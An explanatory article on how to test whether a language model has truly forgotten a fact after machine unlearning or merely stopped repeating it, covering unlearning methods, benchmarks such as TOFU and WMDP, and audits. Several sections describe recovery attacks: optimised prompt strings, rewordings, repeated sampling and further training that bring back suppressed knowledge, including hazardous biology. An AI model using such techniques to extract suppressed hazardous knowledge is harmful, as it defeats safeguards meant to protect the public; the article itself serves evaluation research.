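# How to test whether a language model has forgotten a fact or only stopped repeating it

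## What unlearning is, and three levels of evidence that it worked

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. There are legal and safety reasons to want this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over articles in the training data. Safety researchers want models without working knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. Deleting the source documents does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

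It is hard to check whether unlearning worked, because a model that no longer answers a question may have lost the fact or may only have stopped giving it in reply to that question. The two cases look the same until somebody asks in a different way.

### How a model holds a fact

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and training lowers it. After enough text, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact by hand.

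Researchers often write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). This notation makes it easy to see which part a question gives and which part it asks for. A direct question, such as "What is the capital of France?", gives the subject and asks for the object. A reverse question, such as "Paris is the capital of which country?", gives the object and asks for the subject. A multi-hop question combines the triple with another one. Answering "Which river runs through the capital of France?" requires both the fact that Paris is the capital of France and the fact that the Seine runs through Paris.

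The triple describes the fact, not how the model stores it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that facts have no separate storage units in a language model. Each fact depends on many weights that also serve other facts and contexts, so a change aimed at one fact can damage unrelated ones. Some methods try to find the weights responsible for a fact and edit only those. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes controlled experiments that count against this approach, in which unlearning worked just as well with updates to randomly chosen regions of a network as with updates to the regions researchers had picked out.

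The clean solution would be to retrain the model without the offending text, but this is usually too expensive. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that the original training of Llama2-7b, a small open model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while its unlearning procedure took about one. Deployed models also attract repeated unlearning requests, and each would require another retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fact may also come from training records that nobody can identify. The capital of France, for example, appears in encyclopedias, novels, hotel reviews and football reports, and removing all of these would remove a lot of other information too. Nearly all practical work therefore adjusts the trained model instead.

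### What to lose and what to keep

The adjustment needs two collections of examples. The forget set holds the facts or texts that the model should lose, and the retain set holds those it should keep. For the running example, the forget set might contain a few question-and-answer pairs about France's capital, and the retain set might cover Lyon, the capital of Spain and some arithmetic. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the common goal as a single quantity to minimise:

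−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the forget set wrong. The weight on retained knowledge is λ, which is zero or larger. If λ is too low, the model gets worse overall, and if it is too high, the model keeps the fact.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two sets pose different problems. The forget set is finite, but forgetting has to carry over to every way of asking about the same facts. The retain set stands in for everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. In practice, the choice of retain examples determines how far forgetting spreads. If no retain example covers other facts about Paris, training the model to forget that Paris is the capital of France may also damage what it knows about the city's museums.

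Three benchmarks supply ready-made sets, and their names recur throughout the literature:

- TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, which the model first learns and then has to unlearn.
- RWKU targets 200 famous real-world entities that models already know from their original training, and includes nine types of adversarial question.
- MUSE uses news articles and books, and tests for verbatim recall, knowledge of the content and leakage of what was in the training data.

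TOFU and MUSE first train the model on the test material, so a tester can also train a copy without the part to be forgotten and compare the two. RWKU provides no such copy, because the model learned its facts during its original training.

### How the methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the right answer less probable. Nothing limits how far the loss can rise, and most words in any text have little to do with the target. In an example from Eldan and Russinovich, a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", and penalising "Harry" mostly teaches the model to misuse the phrase "my name is". GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

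Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones. Let p be the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer, and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimises (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ), where β is a positive setting. The push against the answer starts as strong as in gradient ascent but weakens as p drops, so the model collapses exponentially more slowly. Shankar and colleagues found that some of the probability taken away from one wording moves to paraphrases of the same answer.

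Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes to represent the text so far. It trains the model so that forget texts produce activations close to a fixed random vector at a chosen layer, while retain texts still produce the same activations as in the original model.

JensUn trains the model to refuse. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) set the target answer to "No idea", repeated or cut to the length of the old answer. On the retain set, they train the model to reproduce the original model's probabilities. They measure the distance to both targets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. When the model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.001, their formulas give a gradient size of about 2 for the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence and below 0.01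 for Jensen–Shannon. The smaller gradient at the start of training avoids a sudden change from which, in their experiments, the model's general quality did not recover.

These designs matter to a tester because they produce different wrong answers. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU move the model away from its old behaviour without giving it a new answer, so it can output gibberish or invent something. JensUn trains the model to answer with a refusal, but Peleg and colleagues found that models trained with it often produce irrelevant text or gibberish. In one of their examples, the model begins with part of the refusal and then runs on about the singer Gwen Stefani. Even a clean "No idea" in reply to the question about France shows only that the refusal training worked, not whether Paris has gone from the weights.

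### Three levels of evidence

"Unlearning worked" can mean three different things, each a stronger claim than the one before and each with its own predictions.

| Level | The claim | Prediction for (France, capital, Paris) | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface suppression | The model no longer gives the fact on the prompts used in unlearning, or on near copies of them | "What is the capital of France?" fails; other wordings may succeed | The unlearning questions and near copies |
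| Paraphrase resistance | The model does not give the fact under any tested rewording of the same question | "Which city serves as France's capital?" fails too; "Paris is the capital of which country?" may succeed | Many rewordings of each question |
| Conceptual removal | The fact is unavailable by any route, as in a model that never learned it | Every route fails, including the question about the river | Reverse and multi-hop questions, deduction from kept facts, text placed before the question, activations, further training |

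A model without the fact will fail every rewording of the question, and a model that fails every rewording will fail the original. But a model can fail the original question and still answer a rewording, or fail every rewording and still contain the fact. A reverse question belongs with conceptual removal because it asks a different question about the same triple instead of rewording the original, and a model can fail in one direction while succeeding in the other.

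Conceptual removal also differs in kind from the weaker claims, surface suppression and paraphrase resistance. Those concern lists of prompts that a tester can work through, whereas conceptual removal means that the fact can't be recovered by any route, and no tester can list every route. A passed test therefore supports removal only for the paths, conditions and times that the testers covered, as Xu and colleagues state. One clear recovery of the fact by any route, beyond what guessing would produce, refutes the claim. How much a failed test counts depends on the scoring and on comparison with a reference model that never learned the fact.

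These labels grade the strength of evidence and are not an official standard. Papers use other terms, of which "suppression" is the most common. It usually means that the model withholds knowledge it still has, and a tester should suspect this when the evidence supports only surface suppression. Some writers use "obfuscation" to mean the same thing, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the field's terminology, reserve it for methods such as RMU that scramble internal representations until the model becomes unreliable on the topic. "Under-forgetting", a term from Peleg and colleagues, means that the fact comes back under a new phrasing, which rules out paraphrase resistance, or under an indirect question, which rules out conceptual removal. "Faithful unlearning" requires that the fact disappear from answers to reworded and multi-hop questions while unrelated facts with similar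 wording stay. "Deep unlearning" requires that nobody can deduce the fact from the facts the model keeps. Both terms are close to conceptual removal but don't cover all of it, since neither includes tests of activations or further training.

Shankar and colleagues use their own three-step scheme: behavioral suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting. The first and third steps match surface suppression and conceptual removal fairly well. The second does not match paraphrase resistance, because it requires the fact to be weakened inside the model, and a model could resist every tested paraphrase with its internal representations intact. They conclude that no family of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, by which they mean equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set.

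Yoon and colleagues go further and would not call most of this work "unlearning". They would reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified part of the training data, with success defined as approximate indistinguishability from a model retrained without that part. In one argument, they ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. They argue that the training data cannot settle this because it is a policy choice. They have a point, and anyone who claims conceptual removal has to say which consequences of a fact the claim includes. Their own standard, however, concerns everything the model gained from certain data, including general skills. If a model learned to reason from unauthorised solutions to mathematics problems, losing the answers to those problems would not meet this standard.

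### The Harry Potter audit

A 2024 audit of one of the first unlearned language models showed the gap between the levels. Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, had tried to make Llama2-7b forget the Harry Potter books. They described the goal as breaking links, such as the one between Harry Potter and Hogwarts, rather than deleting names. They needed to know what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point in the text. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the series, with generic replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They swapped the replacements into the text and recorded the original model's predictions. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books and lowered the scores of words that this copy favoured more strongly than the original did. Then they trained the model to make the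 resulting generic predictions on the real text.

The samples looked convincing. Given "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the unlearned model continued with "a talking cat and a dragon". Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed; on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the score went from 0.663 to 0.665. The main measure of forgetting was Familiarity. GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of Harry Potter prompts from 0 to 3 for references to the books that were not already in the prompt. A grade of 3 counted as 1 point, a grade of 2 as 0.2 and anything lower as 0, and Familiarity was the average over all continuations. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

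Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) then ran a wider set of tests on the same model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its Familiarity score stayed below the original model's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, but this is weak evidence of forgetting because the original also did poorly in those languages. The score rose when they put short plot summaries or the opening lines of the first book before the prompt, and when the prompt begged for help in remembering the stories. Trivia questions gave the strongest evidence against the claim that the model had forgotten. On a set of 1,239 questions, the unlearned model came close to the original when choosing between two answers and did slightly better than the original when writing a short answer. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations could also identify the right answers to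 the easier questions as accurately as classifiers trained on the original's.

Lynch and colleagues think the Familiarity score suited the method too well, because a high score requires the model to produce words peculiar to Harry Potter, which the training had taught it to avoid. The model can answer a two-choice question without those words, by choosing A or B. A weakness of the audit is that it compared the unlearned model with the original, not with a model never trained on the books, and guessing alone gets half of all two-choice questions right. But guessing is unlikely to explain short written answers as good as the original model's. The result refutes conceptual removal for this model and supports little more than surface suppression.

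Testing has since moved from one score per topic towards many questions per fact. Peleg and colleagues ask for each fact directly, in reverse and indirectly, with fifteen variants of every question, and count the fact as forgotten only if no answer reveals it.

### Whether removal methods remove

Ren and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem with the Harry Potter model extends to other unlearning methods. They grouped the methods in the literature by purpose. Removal-intended methods, chiefly gradient ascent and variants such as GradDiff and NPO, are meant to erase the knowledge from the weights. Suppression-intended methods, which include refusal training and RMU, are meant to control the output, even if the model still holds the knowledge. Ren and colleagues concluded that, in practice, the removal-intended methods behave much like the suppression-intended ones.

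Part of their case is that supposedly forgotten facts can be recovered. Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose work Ren and colleagues review, found that a model unlearned by gradient ascent could still produce the right answer when given only part of a TOFU question. Yuan and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of text to add to the question, and recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Further training on other material can also bring facts back.

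A more informative experiment compared a model's activations on TOFU questions about forgotten authors, retained authors and authors absent from training. The three groups should produce similar activations, since all the authors come from the same invented collection, and successful removal should make the forgotten authors resemble those absent from training. Instead, the activations for the forgotten authors formed a cluster far from both other groups, and stronger unlearning tended to go with a wider separation. When the experimenters mixed a forgotten question into an ordinary one, the model's answer to the ordinary question also got worse. Ren and colleagues infer that the forgotten material has become a signal to answer badly. The training objective in effect rewards more errors whenever this material appears in the prompt, and a model can produce those errors without losing the fact.

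*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Most of the twelve major unlearning methods it tested left the unlearned information in the middle layers, where Jang could restore it by adjusting the activations while the model ran.

The evidence has gaps. Chen and colleagues, also cited by Ren, found that recovery attacks which optimise the model's numerical input directly can force out text that the model never saw, so the success of such an attack does not show that the knowledge survived. The cluster experiment used invented authors that the model had learned shortly before, and facts learned throughout the original training may behave differently. No existing framework guarantees removal in a language model. At most, the evidence supports a presumption that a method deserves no more credit for aiming at removal than for aiming at suppression, until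 tests beyond the unlearning prompts show otherwise.

Ren and colleagues think many commercial products don't need true removal. If the model no longer reproduces the material under expected conditions of use, suppression may be enough, and a developer may reasonably prefer it because it tends to do less damage to the model's general quality. They make an exception where data-protection law demands strong guarantees, and they still regard removal as the right goal for research. Shankar and colleagues say the choice depends on what an attacker can do. Suppression works only against people who can do no more than send prompts, and only under standard conditions, whereas true forgetting would hold even against someone with the weights. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch what users ask and filter the replies. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot control the prompts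 or stop anyone from training the model further, so suppression offers little protection.

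## What a wrong answer proves

A right answer beyond what guessing would produce shows that conceptual removal failed, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it succeeded, because the model may be refusing, producing gibberish or failing at every question it gets. Even models that have had nothing removed give wrong answers about facts they hold. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured what three language models know by scoring candidate answers, first from each model's internal activations and then from its output. The internal scores showed more knowledge in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%.

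### How much one failure counts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Here the first explanation is that the model lacks the fact, and the second is that it holds the fact but suppresses it.

A wrong answer is almost no evidence that a model lacks a fact when a model that was only suppressing the fact would also be very likely to fail. Suppose that a model suppressing the fact fails a direct question 95% of the time, and a model that lacks it fails 99% of the time and otherwise guesses correctly. A failure is then 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, times as likely from the model that lacks the fact. A tester who thought both explanations equally likely beforehand should now put the probability that the model lacks the fact at 51%.

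Now suppose that the tester runs a set of tests that includes rewordings, reverse questions and multi-hop questions. A suppressed model has a 10% chance of getting through the set without revealing the fact, and an ignorant model has a 99% chance. The ratio is 9.9, so if the model reveals nothing, a tester who started at even odds would now give ignorance a probability of about 91%. Methods meant to remove knowledge have often turned out to suppress it, so a tester might instead start by giving ignorance a probability of 10%. The same result would then raise it only to 52%.

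The same calculation applies to right answers. On the direct question, the suppressed model answers correctly 5% of the time and the ignorant one 1%, so one right answer favours suppression by five to one. Across a hundred separate facts, five right answers and 95 wrong ones favour it by about 62 to one.

By the same calculation, a hundred failures out of a hundred would favour ignorance by about 62 to one if the failures were independent, but they usually aren't. A model trained to reply "No idea" to anything about France will fail a hundred questions about France for the same reason, so together those failures are little more evidence than one.

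### Failures that don't come from ignorance

Refusing to answer is the simplest way for a model to pass a forgetting test without having forgotten. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that only refuses. A filter compares each question with the forget set and, when the two are close, adds a refusal instruction to the prompt. The paper scores forgetting by the probability that the model gives to the true answers, with a higher score meaning more forgetting. On a small part of TOFU, the refusal control scored 0.13. The paper's own method, which uses the same filter but rotates the model's activations away from the forget topic, scored 0.68. The refusal instruction changed the reply but left the probability of the right answer mostly unchanged.

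Gibberish can also be mistaken for forgetting. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model trained with NPO to forget hazardous biology. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the model scored 26% however often it was sampled, about what guessing among four options would give. When it had to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish, in which a second model acting as judge found no leaked knowledge. When given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it picked that option more than 90% of the time. Judged by scores alone, this is a perfect result, but a model that had never studied biology would still write readable sentences and make a guess.

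Gradient ascent shows how severe general damage can be. Singh and colleagues applied it and several other methods to LPF, their set of 100 forget questions about lesser-known historical events. Win rate compares the quality of the model's replies to general prompts before and after unlearning, and 0.5 means no change. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Win rate |
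|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 23.4% | 0 |
| GradDiff | 2% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

The gradient ascent and JensUn models have the same forget accuracy, but the gradient ascent model can no longer answer anything, so its failures on the forget questions give no information about those facts. JensUn's failures are more informative because the model still answers related questions. Singh and colleagues also checked whether its trained refusal had spread to the retain questions, and found a refusal or a broken reply in only 4.2% of 4,000 answers.

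MMLU is a poor way to detect this kind of damage. It counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model can do well without being able to write a sentence. GradDiff lowered the score by only about two points, although the model often repeated a single token when asked to write. On RWKU, gradient ascent lowered the MMLU score from 63.4% to 57.2%, with a win rate of 0.01.

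Damage can also be local. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer. To find these holes, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For example, a forget text on mixing two substances into a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. A judge model graded the replies from 1 to 10. After a model had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU, 45.7% of its replies to these questions received the lowest grade, against none before. For a version of gradient ascent aimed at harmful advice, the figure was 75.2%.

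They also used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. The RMU model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of the questions found for it this way, even though its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%. The search kept only questions that had already drawn gibberish, so the 98.7% doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions. The neighbouring questions are a fairer measure because nobody selected them for failure. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also read images.

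A model may answer a question wrongly because of wider damage to its knowledge, rather than the loss of one fact. The RMU model could not give a coherent reply when asked how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology, so its failure on a question about a dangerous virus doesn't show that it lost the dangerous fact in particular. In one experiment, the damage seems to have hidden knowledge the model still had. Ko and colleagues took a model that gave no harmful replies and trained it on the harmless questions it had been failing. Its answers improved, but it also began giving harmful replies again, at a rate of 10% with one training objective and 90% with another.

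A model can also fail a question because it never learned the answer. The original model produced only 76 of the 100 LPF facts, even though Singh and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model produced it in response to any of several versions of the question. The other 24 would look forgotten in almost any model, including one that had not undergone unlearning.

### Right answers that don't come from memory

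Some tests make the opposite error and show knowledge where there is none. Many TOFU questions need only a yes or a no, such as whether an invented author's books are available in other languages. Singh and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of the author has a 50% chance of answering these correctly. Asking the same question in several wordings makes the problem worse if a single right answer counts as knowing the fact. A model that guessed independently on ten wordings would get at least one right 99.9% of the time.

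Open questions can be guessable too. One question in MUSE asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 replies from a model retrained without the forget set, and at least one gave 669, presumably because a number close to 666 is a natural guess.

A dataset may also contain patterns that give its answers away. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a multiple-choice version of TOFU on Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. Training the model on some of the questions also raised its accuracy on held-out questions, whose answers it should not have known. The training had evidently taught it what right answers in this dataset tend to look like. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

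Sometimes the prompt supplies the answer. One kind of attack automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before any question. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information such a string could hold. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. The attack had reached almost 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, a set of about 1,300 with four options each. Recording the right option for that share of the questions takes about 1,430 bits, which would fit in the string.

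This shows only that the string has room for the answers, so they also trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then searched for a string that worked well on that model. Placed in front of the same questions, the string raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama model, without the extra training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The search had used a model trained on the answers. A tester who searches with the unlearned model alone has no such source of answers, but the attack that Feng and colleagues criticise also guides its search with the original model, which still contains them.

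### Comparing with the original model and with real ignorance

Several of these problems have a simple remedy, which is to put every question to the original model first and drop those it can't answer. The tester can then report the fall in accuracy relative to where the model started. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) gives the forgetting rate as:

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

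The rate is 0 if accuracy has not changed and 1 if the model gets every question wrong. A final accuracy of 0.2 is a larger fall for a model that began at 0.9 than for one that began at 0.4, so the rate is 0.78 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The forgetting rate is misleading when guessing gets many questions right. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU. The forgetting rate is 0.54, which makes the unlearning look about half complete. But guessing alone gives 25%, and subtracting those 25 points from both accuracies raises the rate to 0.88.

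Nobody can calculate the guessing rate for open questions in advance, so the tester needs a reference model. *TOFU* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, uses a copy trained without the forget set. Its main measure, forget quality, is based on the probability a model assigns to wrong answers relative to the right one. It computes this ratio for every forget question on both models, then runs a statistical test on the two sets of ratios. A p-value above 0.05 means the test detected no clear difference.

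This is a demanding comparison, but passing it doesn't prove that the content was removed. On the smallest forget set, the activation-rotating method of Turani and colleagues reached a p-value of 0.77, far above the threshold, whereas the refusal control reached 0.003. Yet their method never changes the weights. As they acknowledge, the forgotten content is still there, and anyone who switched off the rotation would have the original model back. The smallest forget set also has only 40 questions, covering two invented authors. On the next set, which has 200 questions covering ten authors, the same method's p-value fell to 0.0014. Forgetting more authors may be harder, but a larger sample also makes a given difference easier to detect, so a high p-value from 40 questions is weak evidence that two models behave alike.

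Nobody can retrain a large commercial model just for a test, so testers need a stand-in for a model that never learned the fact. One option is a model whose training ended before the fact existed, as Phi-1.5's did for TOFU. This can work for a recent event or a new book, but not for the capital of France, which every useful language model has learned. An older model may also be weaker overall, and therefore worse at guessing than a capable model that never learned the fact. Another option is to ask the unlearned model itself about invented people and places, in the same format as the real questions. If it guesses fluently about an invented country but answers "No idea" about France, it is not responding to France as it does to a subject it never learned. Testers can also avoid most of the problem by choosing questions whose answers are very hard to guess. LPF asks for particular dates, names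 and places for this reason.

### Deciding whether a reply is right

Many benchmarks score replies with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the reply and in the reference answer, allowing gaps. One common version divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The wrong reply "The capital of France is Lyon" matches five words out of six and scores 0.83. The right reply "Paris" matches one and scores 0.17. A tester who takes a high score to mean that the model still holds the fact would misjudge both replies.

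Reisizadeh and colleagues found this problem in TOFU, where the reference answers are full sentences and only a few words contain the fact. A measure that compares the meaning of whole texts had the same problem. They still used ROUGE for the news questions in MUSE, where it makes more sense because the reference answers are short keywords. A low score is ambiguous too. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that low overlap can't distinguish a proper refusal from a fluent, made-up answer.

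Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with a language-model judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which decides whether a model's reply is correct given the question and the right answer. On RWKU, this changed the ranking of unlearning methods. To check the judge, Singh and colleagues showed six people 360 replies with its verdicts and asked whether each verdict was right. All six gave the same answer on 96.7% of the replies, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs closely, far better than ROUGE-L did.

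The check is reassuring, but the 96.7% measures agreement among the people, not the judge's accuracy. The people also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. And the right answers in LPF are short and specific, which makes grading very easy.

A yes-or-no verdict can hide partial leaks. The correct answer to one TOFU question, about the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, is Moshe Ben-David. The retrained reference model invented "Amos Golan". A model unlearned with BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, produced "Yitzhak Ben-David", which Reisizadeh and colleagues counted as successful forgetting. The matching surname may be a coincidence or a trace of the real answer. *BLADE* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge to grade leakage as none, partial or full. It then combines this grade with grades for retained knowledge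 and reply quality in a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a model that had forgotten by collapsing, like the gradient-ascent model on LPF, would score zero.

A model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on how its answer is read. When Feng and colleagues applied the automated string attack to WMDP's biology questions, accuracy was 53.9% if they took the most probable letter as the answer and 26.3% if the model had to write its answer out. The letter can also understate what a model knows. Reisizadeh and colleagues found replies in which the model chose the wrong option and then revealed hazardous knowledge in its explanation.

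### Sampling more than one reply

Most tests use a single reply generated by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. If unlearning moves "Paris" from the most probable answer to the second most probable, greedy decoding will never produce it, but some users will still see it.

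Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested the Harry Potter model in this way in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. The model seemed to have forgotten the answers under greedy decoding, but its sampled replies contained some of them. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The true probability may be lower, and the bound depends partly on the number of samples.

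The reasoning behind the bound is easiest to follow when no leak appears at all. If each reply leaks with probability p, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest leak rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A single clean reply rules out only leak rates above 95%. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 clean replies, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 replies for individual TOFU questions. Even if all 1,024 were clean, the leak rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean many leaks in a service with millions of users.

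Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how much a model leaks when a user keeps asking. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k samples. A model that leaks in 2% of its replies has a 92% chance of leaking at least once in 128. The first token often determines whether the model leaks the answer. In one of their examples, the right answer begins with "1", a token that greedy decoding never picks. When sampling does pick it, the rest of the answer follows with high probability.

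Measured leakage therefore depends on the sampling settings. Top-p limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total. At a top-p of 0.2, TOFU leakage barely rose with more samples, because the model rarely chose anything but the most probable token. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one reply implied the right answer, with no top-p limit. RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples the model, adds the leaking replies to the forget set and trains again.

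| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 57% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues take the rising figures as proof that almost all existing methods fail to forget. That conclusion is too strong, because the retrained model, whose training data excluded the forgotten authors, still gives a right answer to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. Only the 12 or so points by which NPO's 75% exceeds that level are evidence of retained knowledge. GradDiff scores much closer to the original model and clearly retains a good deal. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout, so this test gives no reason to think that it leaks.

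RULE's 4% is far below the score of a model that never learned the facts. General damage can't be the cause, because RULE scores slightly better than the original model on retained questions. The model must be avoiding correct answers that a model without the facts would sometimes guess. It may have learned to stop guessing about these authors, or it may still hold enough information about the right answers to avoid them. Leak@k can't distinguish between these explanations.

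## Rewording the question

Sampling many replies to one question shows how often that question elicits the fact, but people will word the question differently. To check for paraphrase resistance, the tester asks the model the same question in many wordings.

### How testers build the questions

The tester starts with questions that have one short right answer and uses language models to reword them. Singh and colleagues had three small models from different developers (Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B) each write five versions of every forget question in LPF, for a total of fifteen per question. Using three models should produce more varied wording, because a single model is likely to repeat similar phrasing.

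The rewordings must keep the question's meaning. Singh and colleagues instructed the models to preserve it, add no new information and return a question, but models don't always follow such instructions. For example, a model might reword "What is the capital of France?" as "What is the largest city in France?" The answer is the same, but a model that had forgotten the capital could still answer from what it knows about populations, and the tester would wrongly record a leak. A rewording can also give away part of the answer, or drop a detail that rules out other answers. The tester can catch most of these errors by reading the list or by having another model compare each version with the original question. Testing every version on the original model also helps, because a version that it fails while answering the other fourteen may be badly written.

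Some unlearning methods train on rewordings, so the tester has to keep training and test wordings separate. If the same sentences appear in both, the test measures only whether the model has suppressed its answers to those wordings. Singh and colleagues had a fourth model, Phi-4-mini, write the training rewordings. This makes overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out, since two models with the same instructions may both produce "Which city is the capital of France?" A simple text comparison finds such duplicates.

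Testers can then add forms that the paraphrasing models wouldn't produce:

- A fill-in-the-blank version turns the question into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of France is ____".
- An alias replaces the subject's name, for example "the French Republic" for France. The alias has to be well known. With an obscure one, the model must first work out what it refers to, and the question becomes a multi-hop question.
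- A translation is informative only if the original model can answer in that language, which was the weakness of the Harry Potter audit's translated prompts.

Singh and colleagues tried two extra question forms on LPF: fill-in-the-blank questions, and questions that gave the first letters of the answer as a hint, such as "Per" for Perboewatan, the volcano whose explosion caused the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. When they added both forms to the test, six of seven models kept the same score and the seventh, trained with NPO, rose from 3% to 4%. They left both forms out of the standard test to save computing time. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues found that strategically reworded questions on TOFU recovered much that plain questions did not, while plain translations recovered little.

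### The worst-case score and the mean

Suppose a tester asks about N facts in m wordings each. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the reply to wording j of question i reveals the fact, and 0 if it doesn't. There are two obvious ways to combine the results:

worst-case score = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ c(i, j)

mean score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/m) × Σⱼ c(i, j)

The worst-case score uses the maximum for each fact, which is 1 if any wording reveals it, so the score is the share of facts revealed at least once. The mean score is the share of all replies that revealed a fact.

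The mean and worst-case scores can differ greatly. If a test asks for 100 facts in fifteen wordings each, and the model gives every fact in response to exactly one wording, the mean is 6.7% and the worst-case score is 100%. If it gives seven facts in response to every wording and never gives the other 93, both scores are 7%. The mean therefore hardly distinguishes a model that holds all 100 facts from one that holds seven. The worst-case score is better for the forget set because a person who wants a fact needs only one wording that works. Singh and colleagues use the mean for the retain set because what matters there is how reliably the model answers ordinary users.

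Adding a wording can only raise the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so a score from nine wordings is not comparable with a score from fifteen.

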